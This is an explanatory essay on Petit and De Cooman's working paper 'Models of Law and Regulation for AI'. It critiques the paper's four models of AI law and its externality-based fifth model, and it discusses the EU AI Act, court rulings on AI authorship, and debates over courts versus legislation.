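# Nicolas Petit and Jerome De Cooman's "Models of Law and Regulation for AI"

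## What the paper is and the question it answers

*Models of Law and Regulation for AI* is a working paper by two legal scholars, Nicolas Petit and Jerome De Cooman, on when artificial intelligence needs its own laws and when existing law and the courts are enough. The European University Institute in Florence published it in October 2020. Petit and De Cooman sort legal thinking about AI into four models, identify a typical fault in each, and propose a fifth, in which the legal response depends on the kind of harm or benefit an AI system causes. Under this fifth model, courts deal with isolated accidents after they happen. Effects on a large part of the population may call for rules in advance, with some testing first. Threats to humanity as a whole justify intervening before any harm has been observed.

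Petit and De Cooman use "AI" to mean systems capable of rational behaviour in a situation. They treat software and robots together because both can act on the world. Their examples are mostly driverless cars, drones, factory robots and automated gardeners.

Petit is a competition lawyer, which is probably why so much of the paper's vocabulary comes from economics. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists a full professorship at the University of Liège from 2009, a visiting fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution from 2018 to 2020, and the chair in competition law at the European University Institute since 2020. De Cooman wrote from Liège. Petit also sat on the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, according to *Nicolas Petit*, a profile by the International Center for Law & Economics. The Commission appointed the group's 52 members in June 2018 and asked them to write ethical guidelines,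 among other things, as Branigan reported in *European Commission Appoints Artificial Intelligence Expert Group, Launches AI Alliance* (2018). The paper finds fault with those guidelines, so Petit is criticising a group he belonged to.

A peer-reviewed version of the working paper, Petit and De Cooman's *Models of Law and Regulation for AI*, came out in July 2021 as a chapter of *The Routledge Social Science Handbook of AI*. The two abstracts are identical except that "chapter" replaces "paper". The working paper is the version to work from because it is open access under a Creative Commons licence and the chapter is not. Few academic works had cited the chapter by January 2026, when the citation database Scopus counted 12 citations, or 11 excluding self-citations.

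### Where the argument came from

Petit and De Cooman call their fifth model "novel", but Petit had been presenting its main idea for four years. It appears in the slides for a lecture he gave in Namur on 8 November 2016, *Intelligences artificielles*.

The lecture starts from two ways lawyers were approaching AI. One goes through the law branch by branch. A copyright lawyer asks whether a machine's output can be an original "work of the mind", a patent lawyer asks whether it involves an inventive step, and each speculates about cases in which an old rule might conflict with the new technology. The other approach, which Petit called pragmatic, starts from a family of applications, such as transport or health care, and collects the legal problems it raises. His main example was a 2016 Stanford report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, which covered eight sectors and nine legal and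 political topics. Petit objected that lawyers using the branch-by-branch method work with imperfect information and create unnecessary legal problems.

The lecture closes with a grid to help a regulator choose a response. Sporadic effects go to the courts. Systemic effects call for regulation in advance, after an experiment where possible. Existential effects call for collective deliberation, with no experiment. Even the term "existernality", coined for an existential effect, appears there in French.

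One cell of that grid later changed, at least in emphasis. In 2016 Petit assigned sporadic and systemic effects to "expertise" and existential ones to "social choice". By 2020 he and De Cooman wanted "a degree of expert and technocratic input" on existential questions too, partly because they feared that democracies would react hastily.

In March 2017 Petit posted a 31-page paper, *Law and Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Robots*. Its abstract states the question more sharply than the 2020 paper does. The question is whether a social planner should adopt special rules and institutions for AI and robots or rely on ordinary property and liability rules, contract law and the courts, which Petit, borrowing from David Hume, called the "fundamental laws of nature". Petit proposed matching the regulatory response to the type of externality (discrete, systemic or existential), and the 2020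 paper repeats that proposal in nearly the same words.

"Models of Law and Regulation for AI" (2020) mainly added a fuller classification, expanding two approaches into four models. Some of this was under way by November 2017, when Petit gave a talk, *L'IA et sa régulation* (2017). The talk kept the 2016 grid but added a heading beside the two approaches for ethics, codes of conduct, standards and labels. In it, Petit asked whether ethics might serve as a debate held before legislation. The 2020 paper made ethics a full model, added risk regulation as another, and identified a characteristic failure of each of the four. It also listed defining properties for the three types of externality, where the slides had offered only examples, and dropped a case study of liability that had taken up a whole section in 2017.

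### The European setting in 2020

The two additions, ethics and risk regulation, follow what European institutions had been producing in the meantime. In April 2019 the High-Level Expert Group published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. According to Digital Watch's *EU High-Level Expert Group presents ethics guidelines for AI*, the guidelines say that AI should be lawful, ethical and robust, and should meet seven more specific requirements. The guidelines were not binding, and Petit and De Cooman report the criticism that they neither contained enforceable legal requirements nor called for any.

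In October 2019, the German Data Ethics Commission, an advisory body to the federal government, instead proposed a pyramid of five risk levels. AI systems at the bottom, where the risk is negligible, would face no special measures, while those at the top, which Petit and De Cooman call "existential", would face a complete or partial ban. In February 2020, the European Commission said in its White Paper on AI that a regulatory framework should concentrate on minimising the risks of harm.

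Petit and De Cooman were thus writing just as European policy moved from principles towards graded legal duties. In *The Developing Law of AI* (2023), the American legal scholar Margot Kaminski saw the same shift on a larger scale. Early debate was about what the law should do when a machine replaces a human actor, such as a driver, but the law taking shape by 2023 was risk regulation.

### Ex ante, ex post and externalities

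The paper relies mainly on two pairs of ideas. The first is the distinction between ex ante and ex post rules. An ex ante rule applies before any harm occurs, as when the state makes people pass a driving test before they may drive. An ex post rule applies afterwards, as when an injured cyclist sues the driver. Ex post rules also shape conduct in advance, because a driver who expects to pay for accidents will usually take more care. But the state has to know what safe driving looks like before it can set a driving test, whereas a court can wait for the accident and look at the facts.

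The second pair is negative and positive externalities, which are harms or benefits that an activity brings to third parties. Exhaust fumes are a negative externality because people on the pavement breathe them. Since drivers don't bear that harm, they drive more than they would if they did. A flu vaccination has a positive externality because it also protects the people the patient meets. They pay nothing for that protection, so too few people get vaccinated. Governments can respond with a tax (on fuel), a subsidy (free vaccinations) or a direct control (a legal limit on emissions).

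Petit and De Cooman apply this to AI. Developers may invest too much in systems that replace workers, if the productivity gains do not make up for the lost jobs and wages. They may also invest too little in ethical standards or "friendly AI", because most of the benefit goes to other people. Petit and De Cooman concede that judging an effect good or bad is quite subjective. Automation that puts people out of work, for example, may also lower prices.

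Taxes, subsidies and controls all need a government to act, but an example in Petit's 2016 lecture shows how an externality can disappear without one. A farmer runs a noisy irrigation robot at night, and a neighbour opens a hotel next door. Making the robot quiet would cost €5,000, while double glazing for the hotel would cost €10,000. If the law gives the hotelier a right to quiet nights, the farmer pays for the refit. If the law lets the farmer make noise, the hotelier does better to pay him €5,000 for the refit than to buy the glazing. The robot is refitted either way, and the law decides only who pays. This result, known as the Coase theorem after the economist Ronald Coase, depends on the neighbours being able to bargain. Where they cannot, Petit's slide puts the cost on whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply. Petit then raises the question of the robot's programmers, who complicate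 the example.

Deciding who should pay was already the hard part of the Belgian law that Petit described. Liability could fall on the person who did the harmful act, the keeper of the thing that did it, or the manufacturer. An autonomous robot that its owner can adapt to many tasks fits none of these categories well, because nobody is quite its keeper while it acts alone and, like a Swiss army knife, it has no single normal use. The opposite problem is equally possible. Manufacturers, who cannot foresee everything their customers will do, could face so many claims that they make only specialised machines.

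Petit and De Cooman's 2020 paper defines its central term, "third parties", unusually broadly, as "any party other than the AI system". Economists normally mean someone outside the transaction, such as a pedestrian who breathes in exhaust fumes. A man whose own robot mower injures his foot is not a third party in that sense, since he bought the machine and its risks came with it, but he is one under the paper's definition. So, it seems, is a worker whom an industrial robot kills on the factory floor, one of the paper's own examples, although the worker has a contract with the factory.

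The wide definition suits a paper meant to cover all of AI law, because almost any injury an AI system causes will count as an externality. But it fits the economics less closely. The textbook case for a tax or a control rests on costs that the price leaves out, and a buyer who understands a product's dangers can refuse it or insist on paying less. The argument for intervention over harm to users therefore needs an extra step, such as showing that buyers cannot judge the risk, but Petit and De Cooman do not supply one. They also depart from their definition a few lines later, when they group the system's "governor", the person in charge of it, with the system itself, as someone who may fail to absorb the costs it creates.

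### Courts or new rules

Part one of the paper describes the first four models. The black letter model concerns how existing statutes and case law apply to an AI system, and the emergent model concerns whether AI needs a new branch of law. The ethical model deals with which moral principles should govern AI, and the risk regulation model with how to make harm less likely or less severe in advance. Part two sets out the typical fault of each model. Part three directly addresses the choice between courts and legislation, and part four offers the fifth model as a way to make that choice.

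The dispute in part three is old. Petit and De Cooman cite the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who thought common-law courts were well able to settle social questions because judges hear conflicts between two social desires that cannot both prevail. They contrast his view with that of Robert Spagnoletti, who argued in 1987 that courts are badly prepared for disputes about science because judges lack the technical knowledge and, in a lawsuit, see the interests of the parties, which may differ from the public interest.

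Petit and De Cooman begin with the case against new rules. Regulation can slow innovation. For example, European data protection law requires firms to process no more personal data than they need, while AI systems depend on large datasets. Interest groups can also bend regulation to their own ends, and the paper uses car insurance as an example. Once cars drive themselves, it makes less sense to force every driver to buy insurance, and liability could move to the manufacturers. Insurers would then have to bargain with a few large companies instead of millions of motorists, which gives them a strong reason to lobby for keeping compulsory driver insurance. Public bodies can also act in their own interest, and a police force may prefer the technology that brings in the most fines.

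The last objection is that rules go out of date. Petit and De Cooman admit that courts are slow too, because a judge hears a question only after a dispute over it. But a legislature must also decide when to act. If it acts early, it knows too little about the technology, and if it waits, the technology may be too entrenched to change. This is the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge wrote about in 1980.

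Relying on courts alone seems worse to Petit and De Cooman. The prospect of lawsuits also frightens investors, especially while nobody knows how judges will apply the old rules. The American law professor Ryan Calo warned that uncertain liability would lead investors to favour robots with a narrow function, whose risks a producer can manage, over open, general-purpose ones. He proposed a partial immunity under which makers would stay liable for unsafe products but not for what customers chose to do with them. Regulation also sometimes helps innovation. The economist Michael Porter argued that strict, well-designed standards push firms to rethink their products, and that the improvements can cover some or all of the cost of complying. The paper's footnotes cite Volkswagen's 2015 emissions scandal as a counterexample, because a demanding standard gave the company a reason to invest in cheating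 software.

It is hard to say which side has the stronger case. Innovation is used as an argument on both sides, and Petit and De Cooman rely on theory and illustration, without estimating whether uncertain liability or premature regulation does more damage. They still conclude that some public policy is necessary. By the end of part three, they don't yet have a way to tell which problems need it, so they use the type of externality to decide.

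## Recognising the model behind a rule and its usual fault

According to Petit and De Cooman, all four models already shape AI law, often several at once and sometimes without the lawmaker noticing. A proposal's label is therefore a poor guide to the model behind it. It is safer to look at whether the proposal starts from an existing rule, a type of machine, a moral principle or an estimate of risk.

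Petit and De Cooman explain the black letter and emergent models with a joke about an alien who lands on Earth, where factories make suits in human sizes. A black letter lawyer tries the suits on the alien and considers alterations. An emergent lawyer opens a tailor's shop. The black letter lawyer's typical mistake is to keep altering suits when the alien needs no clothes and would like a soundproof helmet because it cannot bear noise.

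### Existing law: the black letter model

This model is recognisable because it starts from a field of law, as in AI and copyright, AI and tax, or AI and employment. Petit and De Cooman return to the copyright and patent questions from Petit's 2016 lecture and add detail. Whether copyright protects a song composed by an AI system may depend on how a court defines originality. Some courts look for a "modicum of creativity", others for the author's own intellectual creation, and others for skill and judgement that go beyond the mechanical. In patent law, an invention must not be obvious to a person skilled in the field. An invention that no human expert would find obvious may be obvious to an AI system that keeps improving itself, so a court would have to decide whose knowledge sets the standard.

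Courts have since answered the simplest version of these questions. Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, applied for patents and a copyright, naming his own AI systems as inventor and author. A US appeals court held in 2022 that only a human being can be an inventor, and the UK Supreme Court ruled the same way in December 2023. In March 2025 another US appeals court held that copyright requires a human author, and the US Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal a year later. Because Thaler said his systems had worked alone, the rulings don't settle how much a person must contribute when working with an AI. The US Copyright Office said in January 2025 that, with current tools, a prompt alone is not enough for copyright, and that whether other contributions are enough depends on the facts of each case.

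Petit and De Cooman see irrelevance as the typical fault of the black letter model. Lawyers need facts to apply their rules to, and those who understand the technology poorly take those facts from science fiction. In most science fiction written before 2000, people in 2015 to 2025 had flying cars, not driverless ones. If lawyers had changed the law to match, we would have detailed but useless rules on flying cars.

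The Thaler cases count against this charge, since the disputes were real (if somewhat staged) and courts resolved them under old statutes. The flying car is also an odd example, because a code for flying cars would be new law for a new machine, which is what the emergent model produces.

Petit and De Cooman argue more convincingly that existing rules lead people to ask the wrong questions. Their example is science fiction, a world ruled by AI in which humans might need minority rights, but copyright offers a more immediate one. A copyright lawyer asks whether a song has an author, when it is probably more important to ask what happens to songwriters once software can produce millions of songs.

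*Asimov for Lawmakers* (De Cooman and Petit, 2023), published two years after the chapter version of their paper, takes a friendlier view of science fiction. De Cooman and Petit still use flying cars as a warning, but they credit Isaac Asimov with predicting, in a 1953 story, roughly when self-driving cars would spread. They adopt Asimov's idea that a prediction deserves more trust the closer it stays to known science. For instance, once physicists had discovered uranium fission, a writer could easily extrapolate to a nuclear bomb.

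Most of the article concerns safety rules built into machines. Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics forbid a robot to harm a human being and require it to obey people and protect itself, in that order of priority. The European Parliament referred to them in a 2017 resolution, and a French member of parliament proposed in 2020 to write them into the preamble of the constitution. De Cooman and Petit find this strange, because Asimov's robot stories are about the Three Laws failing. They conclude that societies tend to turn first to built-in rules when a technology is unfamiliar, that such rules fail, that people with expertise and common sense have to deal with the failures, and that ordinary law remains necessary throughout. A proposal for "safety by design" therefore also needs to settle who intervenes and who pays when the design fails.

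### One question, two models: legal personhood

A legal person can own property, make contracts and go to court. The question of whether an AI system should be a legal person comes up in both the black letter and the emergent model, but the answer rests on different grounds in each.

In the black letter model, the lawyer looks at why the law has recognised non-human persons before. The law gave companies legal personality to promote trade, and gave trees a degree of it to protect the environment. The lawyer then asks whether personhood for AI would serve either purpose. In the emergent model, the lawyer studies the machine. The American legal scholar Lawrence Solum did this in 1992 when he asked whether an AI could serve as a trustee, someone who manages property for another person's benefit. Petit and De Cooman liken the method to a Turing test, which judges a machine by whether it can pass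 for human.

Petit and De Cooman warn that the emergent method favours machines that resemble us, such as the humanoid robot Asimo or the voice assistant Siri, because studies show that people treat computers much as they treat other people. The warning seems right, since a trading program with no face or voice might have more practical use for a bank account than a robot that chats.

The personhood question also shows that a question's starting point is a more reliable sign of the model behind it than its verb. Petit and De Cooman say that black letter lawyers ask "Does the law…" while emergent lawyers ask "Should the law…". But their own black letter version of the personhood question is whether AI *should* become a legal person in order to promote trade, which starts from an old purpose rather than a new machine.

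Legislators have mostly declined to grant AI legal personhood. The European Parliament's 2017 resolution proposed considering a special legal status for the most advanced robots, but the EU never enacted it. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed statutes that deny personhood to AI. Both statutes also deny it to animals and parts of nature, which suggests that the legislators were at least as concerned about personhood for nature as about personhood for AI.

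### New law: the emergent model

Petit called this approach pragmatic in 2016. It starts with the machine, as in books on "the law of driverless cars" or "the law of drones", and so brings in matters that rarely come up when lawyers work field by field, such as professional licensing, taxation and voting. It also leads to design questions, such as how to program a legal duty into a system before anyone uses it.

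The fault is redundancy. If a robot gardener causes damage while mowing a lawn, Petit and De Cooman see no need for a law of robot gardeners, because ordinary liability rules can deal with the damage. They take the point from Frank Easterbrook, an American judge who mocked the "law of the horse" in 1996, and they present his phrase as a gibe at making special law whenever a technology appears. Easterbrook was making the narrower argument that law schools should not teach a separate course on cyberspace. Many cases concern the sale of horses, or people kicked by horses, but he thought a student would learn more from studying contracts and torts than from collecting all those cases.

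Lawrence Lessig replied in 1999 that cyberspace does teach something general. Law regulates behaviour, but so do social norms, markets and what he called architecture, the way the physical world or a computer system is built. A shopkeeper can usually see that a customer is a child, but the operator of a 1990s website couldn't tell unless someone changed the code, which the law could push people to do. Studying cyberspace thus taught lawyers about regulation through architecture, which they had tended to overlook. Lessig's reply fits AI well, since developers decide much of what a system will and won't do before any court sees it.

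Petit and De Cooman also argue that the law governing AI will tend to copy the law governing human conduct, because AI imitates human conduct. They think scholars miss this because people overestimate AI, especially programs that communicate in ordinary language.

This argument was weak in 2020 and is weaker now. It relies on Marvin Minsky's definition of AI as making machines do things that would require intelligence if people did them. That definition describes the task and leaves open whether the machine does it in a human way or only as well as a human. By 2026 AI systems have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, so the claim that they merely imitate people no longer holds, and a general presumption that scholars overestimate them is out of date. The robot gardener example still works, though, because the owner of a ruined flower bed wants compensation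 however clever the machine is, and existing law can provide it.

A more useful check is whether the new law puts a duty on someone whom existing law leaves out. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does. Ordinary traffic law punishes the driver, but the Act provides for a company to be responsible for how an authorised self-driving car behaves, and gives the person in the driving seat immunity from many driving offences.

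The EU's recent ban on "nudification" systems, which make fake nude images of real people, is a closer case. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) acknowledges that the same conduct may already break other laws, including criminal law, so the ban may be partly redundant for the person who makes the image. But it also applies to suppliers, who may not market a system intended to make such images, or one that foreseeably and repeatedly produces them without reasonable safeguards.

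### Principles: the ethical model

The sign of the ethical model is a list of principles, usually in a non-binding document. The lists look much alike because they draw on medical ethics. They tend to include doing good, avoiding harm, respecting autonomy and acting justly. AI ethics has added the ability to explain a decision.

Petit and De Cooman find three schools of moral philosophy in these documents:

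- Virtue ethics looks for good character, often as a middle way between extremes. A duty to explain an AI system's decisions is such a middle way, because it requires some accountability but not full disclosure.
- Duty-based ethics judges an act by whether it follows a moral rule, whatever the results. The difficulty appears when a murderer at the door asks an AI home assistant where its owner is, and the assistant has a duty never to lie.
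- Consequentialism judges an act by its effects, as the EU's 2019 guidelines do when they aim to maximise the benefits of AI and minimise its risks.

The paper's summary table reverses two labels, calling duty-based ethics "teleological" and consequentialism "ontological". Philosophers normally use "teleological" for consequentialist theories, which judge acts by their ends, and contrast them with duty-based theories.

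Borrowing principles from medicine also has a weakness. A doctor and a patient usually want the same thing, while a developer and a user may not, and rules stop hospitals from putting budgets ahead of patients. In AI, much depends on whether developers choose to follow the principles. Petit and De Cooman cite an experiment by Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill (2018) as evidence that ethical statements have little or no effect on developers. McNamara and colleagues gave 11 short workplace dilemmas to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. They told some participants to consider the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, and compared their answers with those of a control group. The code made no observable difference. The experiment is modest, since it tested only the effect of reading a code before a questionnaire,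 and a code that an employer enforces might work better.

Two of the three faults Petit and De Cooman list are ethics lobbying and ethics shopping. In ethics lobbying, or ethics washing, companies or public bodies promote soft principles to delay or replace binding law. In ethics shopping, companies move research to countries with weak standards, and may then export the resulting systems. The EU has acted against both. Its 2019 ethics guidelines did not prevent the AI Act, which is binding and entered into force in August 2024. The Act also covers systems sold in the EU wherever the developer is based, although it is easier to apply to the finished system than to the research behind it.

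The remaining fault is relativism. Petit and De Cooman write that "there is no single ethics" and cite the Moral Machine, an online experiment run from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as evidence. Visitors saw a driverless car about to kill someone and chose between two outcomes, such as hitting a pedestrian or swerving and killing the passengers. The scenarios varied factors such as the number of victims, their age and sex, and whether they were crossing legally. The researchers collected 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories, and identified three clusters of countries, which they called Western, Eastern and Southern. Respondents from individualistic cultures more strongly preferred to save the larger group, and those from poorer countries with weaker institutions were more lenient towards people who crossed illegally.

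These results do not support Petit and De Cooman's conclusion. They write that collectivist cultures tend to spare the old, but the study found only that these cultures had a weaker preference for sparing the young. Worldwide, respondents strongly favoured saving people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The participants were also volunteers on a website, not a representative sample of their countries. Even complete disagreement would show only that people hold different moral views, not that no view is better than the others.

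When people disagree, a legislature has to choose, and it may choose against the majority. Under Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving, a car's system must not weigh people by personal characteristics when a crash will endanger human life either way. That rules out the preference for sparing the young that most Moral Machine players expressed.

### Probability and harm: the risk regulation model

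Risk regulation is easy to recognise because its rules apply before harm occurs, focus on product design (for example, requiring an off switch or a human supervisor), and become stricter as the estimated risk rises. The method is close to cost-benefit analysis. A regulator estimates how likely and how severe a harm would be, then compares that with the technology's benefits and the cost of the rule.

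The precautionary principle is meant for cases where nobody can make the estimate. Under its best-known version, in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective prevention when a threat is serious or irreversible. Petit and De Cooman treat the principle as a moral duty to do everything possible to avoid catastrophe, and see it behind calls to ban autonomous weapons, facial recognition and the scoring of citizens. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein has pressed the well-known objection that precautions carry risks too, so a strong form of the principle can forbid the precaution as well as the danger.

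Petit and De Cooman call the fault here knee-jerk regulation, an unwarranted use of the precautionary principle after a disaster and a public outcry. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, some countries with little exposure to earthquakes decided to abandon nuclear power and turned to fossil fuels. For AI, Petit and De Cooman imagine a plane crash caused by a faulty autopilot. The public tolerates fewer accidents from machines than from people, so the government bans AI-operated planes, even though human pilots may be more dangerous and the real problem is how pilots and automation work together.

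The definition includes the word "unwarranted", so the term doesn't help much until one knows what makes a reaction unwarranted. The two examples suggest an answer, since in both the government misjudges the cause of the accident and ignores the dangers of whatever replaces the banned technology.

The bans in the AI Act are narrow, although their origins suggest a knee-jerk reaction. Kaminski and Selbst (2026), in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, found that almost all of them can be traced to particular news stories, and the nudification ban also followed a wave of abuse. That ban still lets companies develop image generators that could produce nude pictures, provided that the systems they market have reasonable safeguards. Public outcry helped produce the rule, but the rule addresses the cause of the harm and allows legitimate uses.

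### Several models in one law: the AI Act

The AI Act is mainly risk regulation. It sets four levels of risk, described in the European Commission's *AI Act*. The top level consists of nine prohibited practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition at work and scraping facial images from the internet. High-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications or scores loan applicants, must meet detailed requirements. Systems with limited risk mostly face transparency duties, and most other systems face no special rules. Legislators later added a separate chapter on general-purpose models.

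The EU's standards bodies were supposed to write technical standards for high-risk systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a later one, and had published only one standard by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service has since updated. The EU responded to the delays by postponing the main duties for high-risk systems in the Digital Omnibus on AI, the same 2026 regulation that banned nudification systems. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*.

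| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | The chapter on general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the remaining rules |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside products that other EU safety laws already cover |

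In *The EU AI Act*, Almada and Petit (2025) argue that the Act mixes two legal traditions, product safety law and the protection of fundamental rights, and that the combination can fail if it ignores the structural differences between them. In another version of the article, they warn that the Act may deliver too little of both.

Kaminski and Selbst describe how product safety regulation differs from the protection of fundamental rights. Product safety regulators accept some harm and recall a product when it proves too dangerous. A court protecting fundamental rights usually asks whether someone violated a right, whatever the measurable damage. The Act leans towards product safety. Outside assessors check AI systems with safety implications, while companies mostly certify their own respect for rights. Many of the authorities that enforce the Act come from product regulation, such as Finland's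 transport and communications agency. The Act gives individuals few rights, chiefly a right to an explanation of certain decisions. A 2025 post on the Oxford Law Blogs makes a similar complaint, that the strictest duties are the ones an auditor can check.

The ethical model's lobbying problem can return here in a new form. The Act says, for example, that training data must be "sufficiently representative", and leaves private standards bodies to work out what that means. Kaminski and Selbst call the result a "legal exoskeleton", hard on the outside and soft within. The Commission can reject a weak standard and write its own specifications, so the companies involved do not make the final decision.

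Kaminski objected in 2023, when the Act was still a draft, that risk regulation of AI is too light. Regulators tend to focus on harms they can measure. An agency that assesses a facial recognition system will work on its error rate and may neglect how constant surveillance affects public life. A perfectly accurate system could make the surveillance worse. Regulators also tend to assume that engineers can fix a technology, when it may be better not to use it. Risk regulation also rarely compensates victims, whose lawsuits can reveal information that regulators missed.

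Petit and De Cooman's list of faults doesn't cover this objection. They warn of regulators who react too strongly, and a reader who checks a proposal only for that will miss a rule that does too little. The final Act partly meets Kaminski's objection. It contains bans. After criticism from data protection authorities, legislators also added a right to an explanation and required some users of high-risk systems, including public bodies, to assess the effects on fundamental rights. Compensation still has to come from other laws.

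Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, makes the opposite complaint, that the Act overregulates by demanding too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus only delayed those demands. Raposo and Kaminski could both be right, since a company can spend a lot on documentation that does little for the person whose job application its software rejected. There is little evidence yet either way, because the rules for hiring software do not apply until December 2027.

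## Choosing between courts and new rules for discrete and systemic harms

Finding the usual fault in a proposal does not settle whether the problem needs a new rule. Petit and De Cooman had only theory and illustrations to rely on when they weighed the objections to new rules. The AI Act now provides some evidence on innovation, capture by interest groups and outdated rules, though little of it is conclusive.

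### What the AI Act adds to the argument

The Porter hypothesis holds that strict standards can prompt innovation. Petit and De Cooman's example is an EU law on scrapped cars, which set a target of 85% reuse and recycling by 2015. The target was far higher than the industry had expected, and manufacturers responded by redesigning cars at the planning stage. The redesign is evidence of innovation, but it doesn't show that the innovation covered the cost of complying.

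The recycling law also gave engineers a numerical target. Developers of high-risk AI systems have no such target yet. Most of the technical standards that should spell out their duties haven't been written, so a company can't redesign its hiring software to meet them. For now, the Act creates much the same uncertainty that Petit and De Cooman feared courts would create.

Petit and De Cooman describe regulatory capture as lobbying, for example by car insurers. In European AI law, regulators' dependence on large technology companies may matter more. Researchers cited in CircleID's *Researchers Warn EU AI Rules Are Deepening Reliance on Big Tech* argue that these companies are becoming "co-stewards" of the rules because regulators rely on their infrastructure and expertise. Judges also rely on people who know an AI system to explain it, often the company's own engineers, but in a lawsuit the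 other side has a reason to challenge what they say.

Interested parties also support some of the research on these questions. CERRE's *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation* (2026), a think-tank report on whether European rules discourage innovation, lists Amazon, Microsoft and several national regulators among the members that contributed. Its authors say the views are their own.

Petit and De Cooman illustrate how rules can lag behind technology with a proposed American regulation that would have limited drones to daylight and the operator's line of sight. At the time, airline pilots already reported flying by hand for only about seven minutes of a typical flight.

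### The Collingridge dilemma

Courts also act late, but they don't have to decide when to act. A legislature does, and the Collingridge dilemma is that there may be no good time. City planners in 1910 could have kept cars out of town centres but saw little reason to. By 1970 they had good reason, but many people lived in suburbs where they needed a car.

Collingridge advised preferring decisions that people can reverse later. For lawmakers, this makes how easily a law can be corrected as important as when it is passed.

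The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act graded AI systems by their use, with strict duties for a program that screens job applicants and none for a spam filter. ChatGPT, which people could use for almost anything, appeared in late 2022. Critics of the Act often cite this as proof that regulators always come too late. Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, calls this story incomplete. Negotiators were still working on the Act when ChatGPT appeared, and they added a chapter on general-purpose models before it passed, which was much easier than amending a finished law would have been.

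Correcting the finished law may be harder. Harcourt, Radaelli and Trein (2026) compared regulation in the EU and the United States in *A question of style?* and found that the EU tries to anticipate risks and cover them with a comprehensive set of rules, which leaves little room to adapt. The US federal government relies mostly on voluntary guidelines, but individual states pass binding laws once a specific danger is clear, and other states can copy the ones that work. They judge the American approach stricter in practice because it is easier to enforce. Trein adds in the University of Exeter's *EU's AI "guardrails" cannot absorb rapid changes in technology, study warns* that adjusting the EU's rules in response to evidence has already proved harder than repealing parts of them.

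The Digital Omnibus partly supports Trein's view, since its main effect on high-risk systems was to postpone the duties that apply to them. But it also banned nudification systems, so the EU did respond to a new harm with a new rule less than two years after the AI Act entered into force. The judgement about enforcement also seems premature, because most high-risk duties don't apply yet. A state law on election deepfakes is easier to enforce than the AI Act partly because it covers much less.

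*The Bathtub of European AI Governance* (2026) takes a more favourable view of the AI Act, ranking it among the potentially most adaptive of the EU's digital laws because it provides for codes of practice, supervised trials and tests in real-world conditions. That potential may not be realised. The legal scholar Thibault Schrepel, whom the paper cites for this judgement, wants lawmakers to go further. In The Regulatory Review's *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union's AI Act* (2025), he proposes requiring lawmakers to revise the law when certain thresholds are exceeded, such as a level of compliance costs for small companies.

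Adaptability can also make the law less stable, which is how EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) sees the Act, describing it as a space for perpetual experimentation. If a company can't tell what the law will require in three years, it is not much better off than if it were waiting for a court to rule.

### Discrete and systemic externalities

Petit and De Cooman try to avoid the dilemma by keeping many problems out of the legislature and testing rules for the rest. They set existential threats aside and sort the other effects of AI into two types. Each type has four properties, and an effect needs only one of them to belong to that type.

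| | Discrete | Systemic |
|---|---|---|
| Who feels it | Personal: individuals | Local: a sizeable part of the population |
| Can anyone foresee it? | Random: it could happen to anyone with equal chance | Predictable: a well-meaning authority could foresee it |
| How often it happens | Rare | Frequent |
| How much it matters | Endurable: it does not drastically change anyone's quality of life | Unsustainable: it changes a group's well-being for good or for a long time |

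Benefits, like harms, can be discrete or systemic. A gardening robot that mistakes the neighbour's cat for a pest and sprays it with pesticide causes a discrete harm. If it clears real pests at night, it provides a discrete benefit. Factory jobs lost to machines are a systemic harm, and the new jobs the same machines create are a systemic benefit.

In one odd example, Petit and De Cooman count better disaster response from monitoring people without their consent as a systemic benefit, and the general loss of privacy as a systemic harm. The same monitoring could easily produce both, but they don't explain how a government should weigh one against the other.

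Petit and De Cooman leave discrete effects to the courts, which apply the ordinary law of property, contract and liability after the event. The cat's owner would sue, and a judge would decide whether the robot's owner or manufacturer should pay. They accept this because such harms cannot affect society much. They also like that different judges can try different solutions, which others can compare and borrow.

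When AI has systemic effects, a government should consider new rules but need not adopt any. As examples, Petit and De Cooman ask whether heavily automated industries should pay a special tax, whether second-hand AI systems need privacy rules to protect their previous owners, and whether the state should subsidise roads built for driverless cars.

Petit's 2016 example of the noisy farm robot, which the 2020 paper leaves out, gives a better reason for this division between courts and new rules. The farmer and the hotelier settle on the cheaper solution, a €5,000 refit, whichever of them holds the legal right, because there are only two of them and both can see what a deal would save.

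Now suppose the robot keeps 200 households awake instead, and quiet nights over the robot's lifetime are worth €50 to each household. The refit is still worthwhile, because it costs €5,000 and quiet is worth €10,000 in total. If the households have a right to quiet, the farmer will pay for the refit, since buying the consent of all 200 would cost more. If the farmer has a right to make noise, the households must contribute €25 each, but each does best by letting the others pay, so they may never raise the money. The law now determines whether the robot is fixed as well as who pays.

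Lawsuits have a similar problem, because hardly anyone hires a lawyer to recover €50. Some legal systems let people pool small claims, but where they can't, a large total loss may never reach a judge. The classification also has a weakness, because the noise in this example fits both categories. It is discrete because each household can endure it, and systemic because 200 households may be most of a village.

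### Testing rules in limited zones

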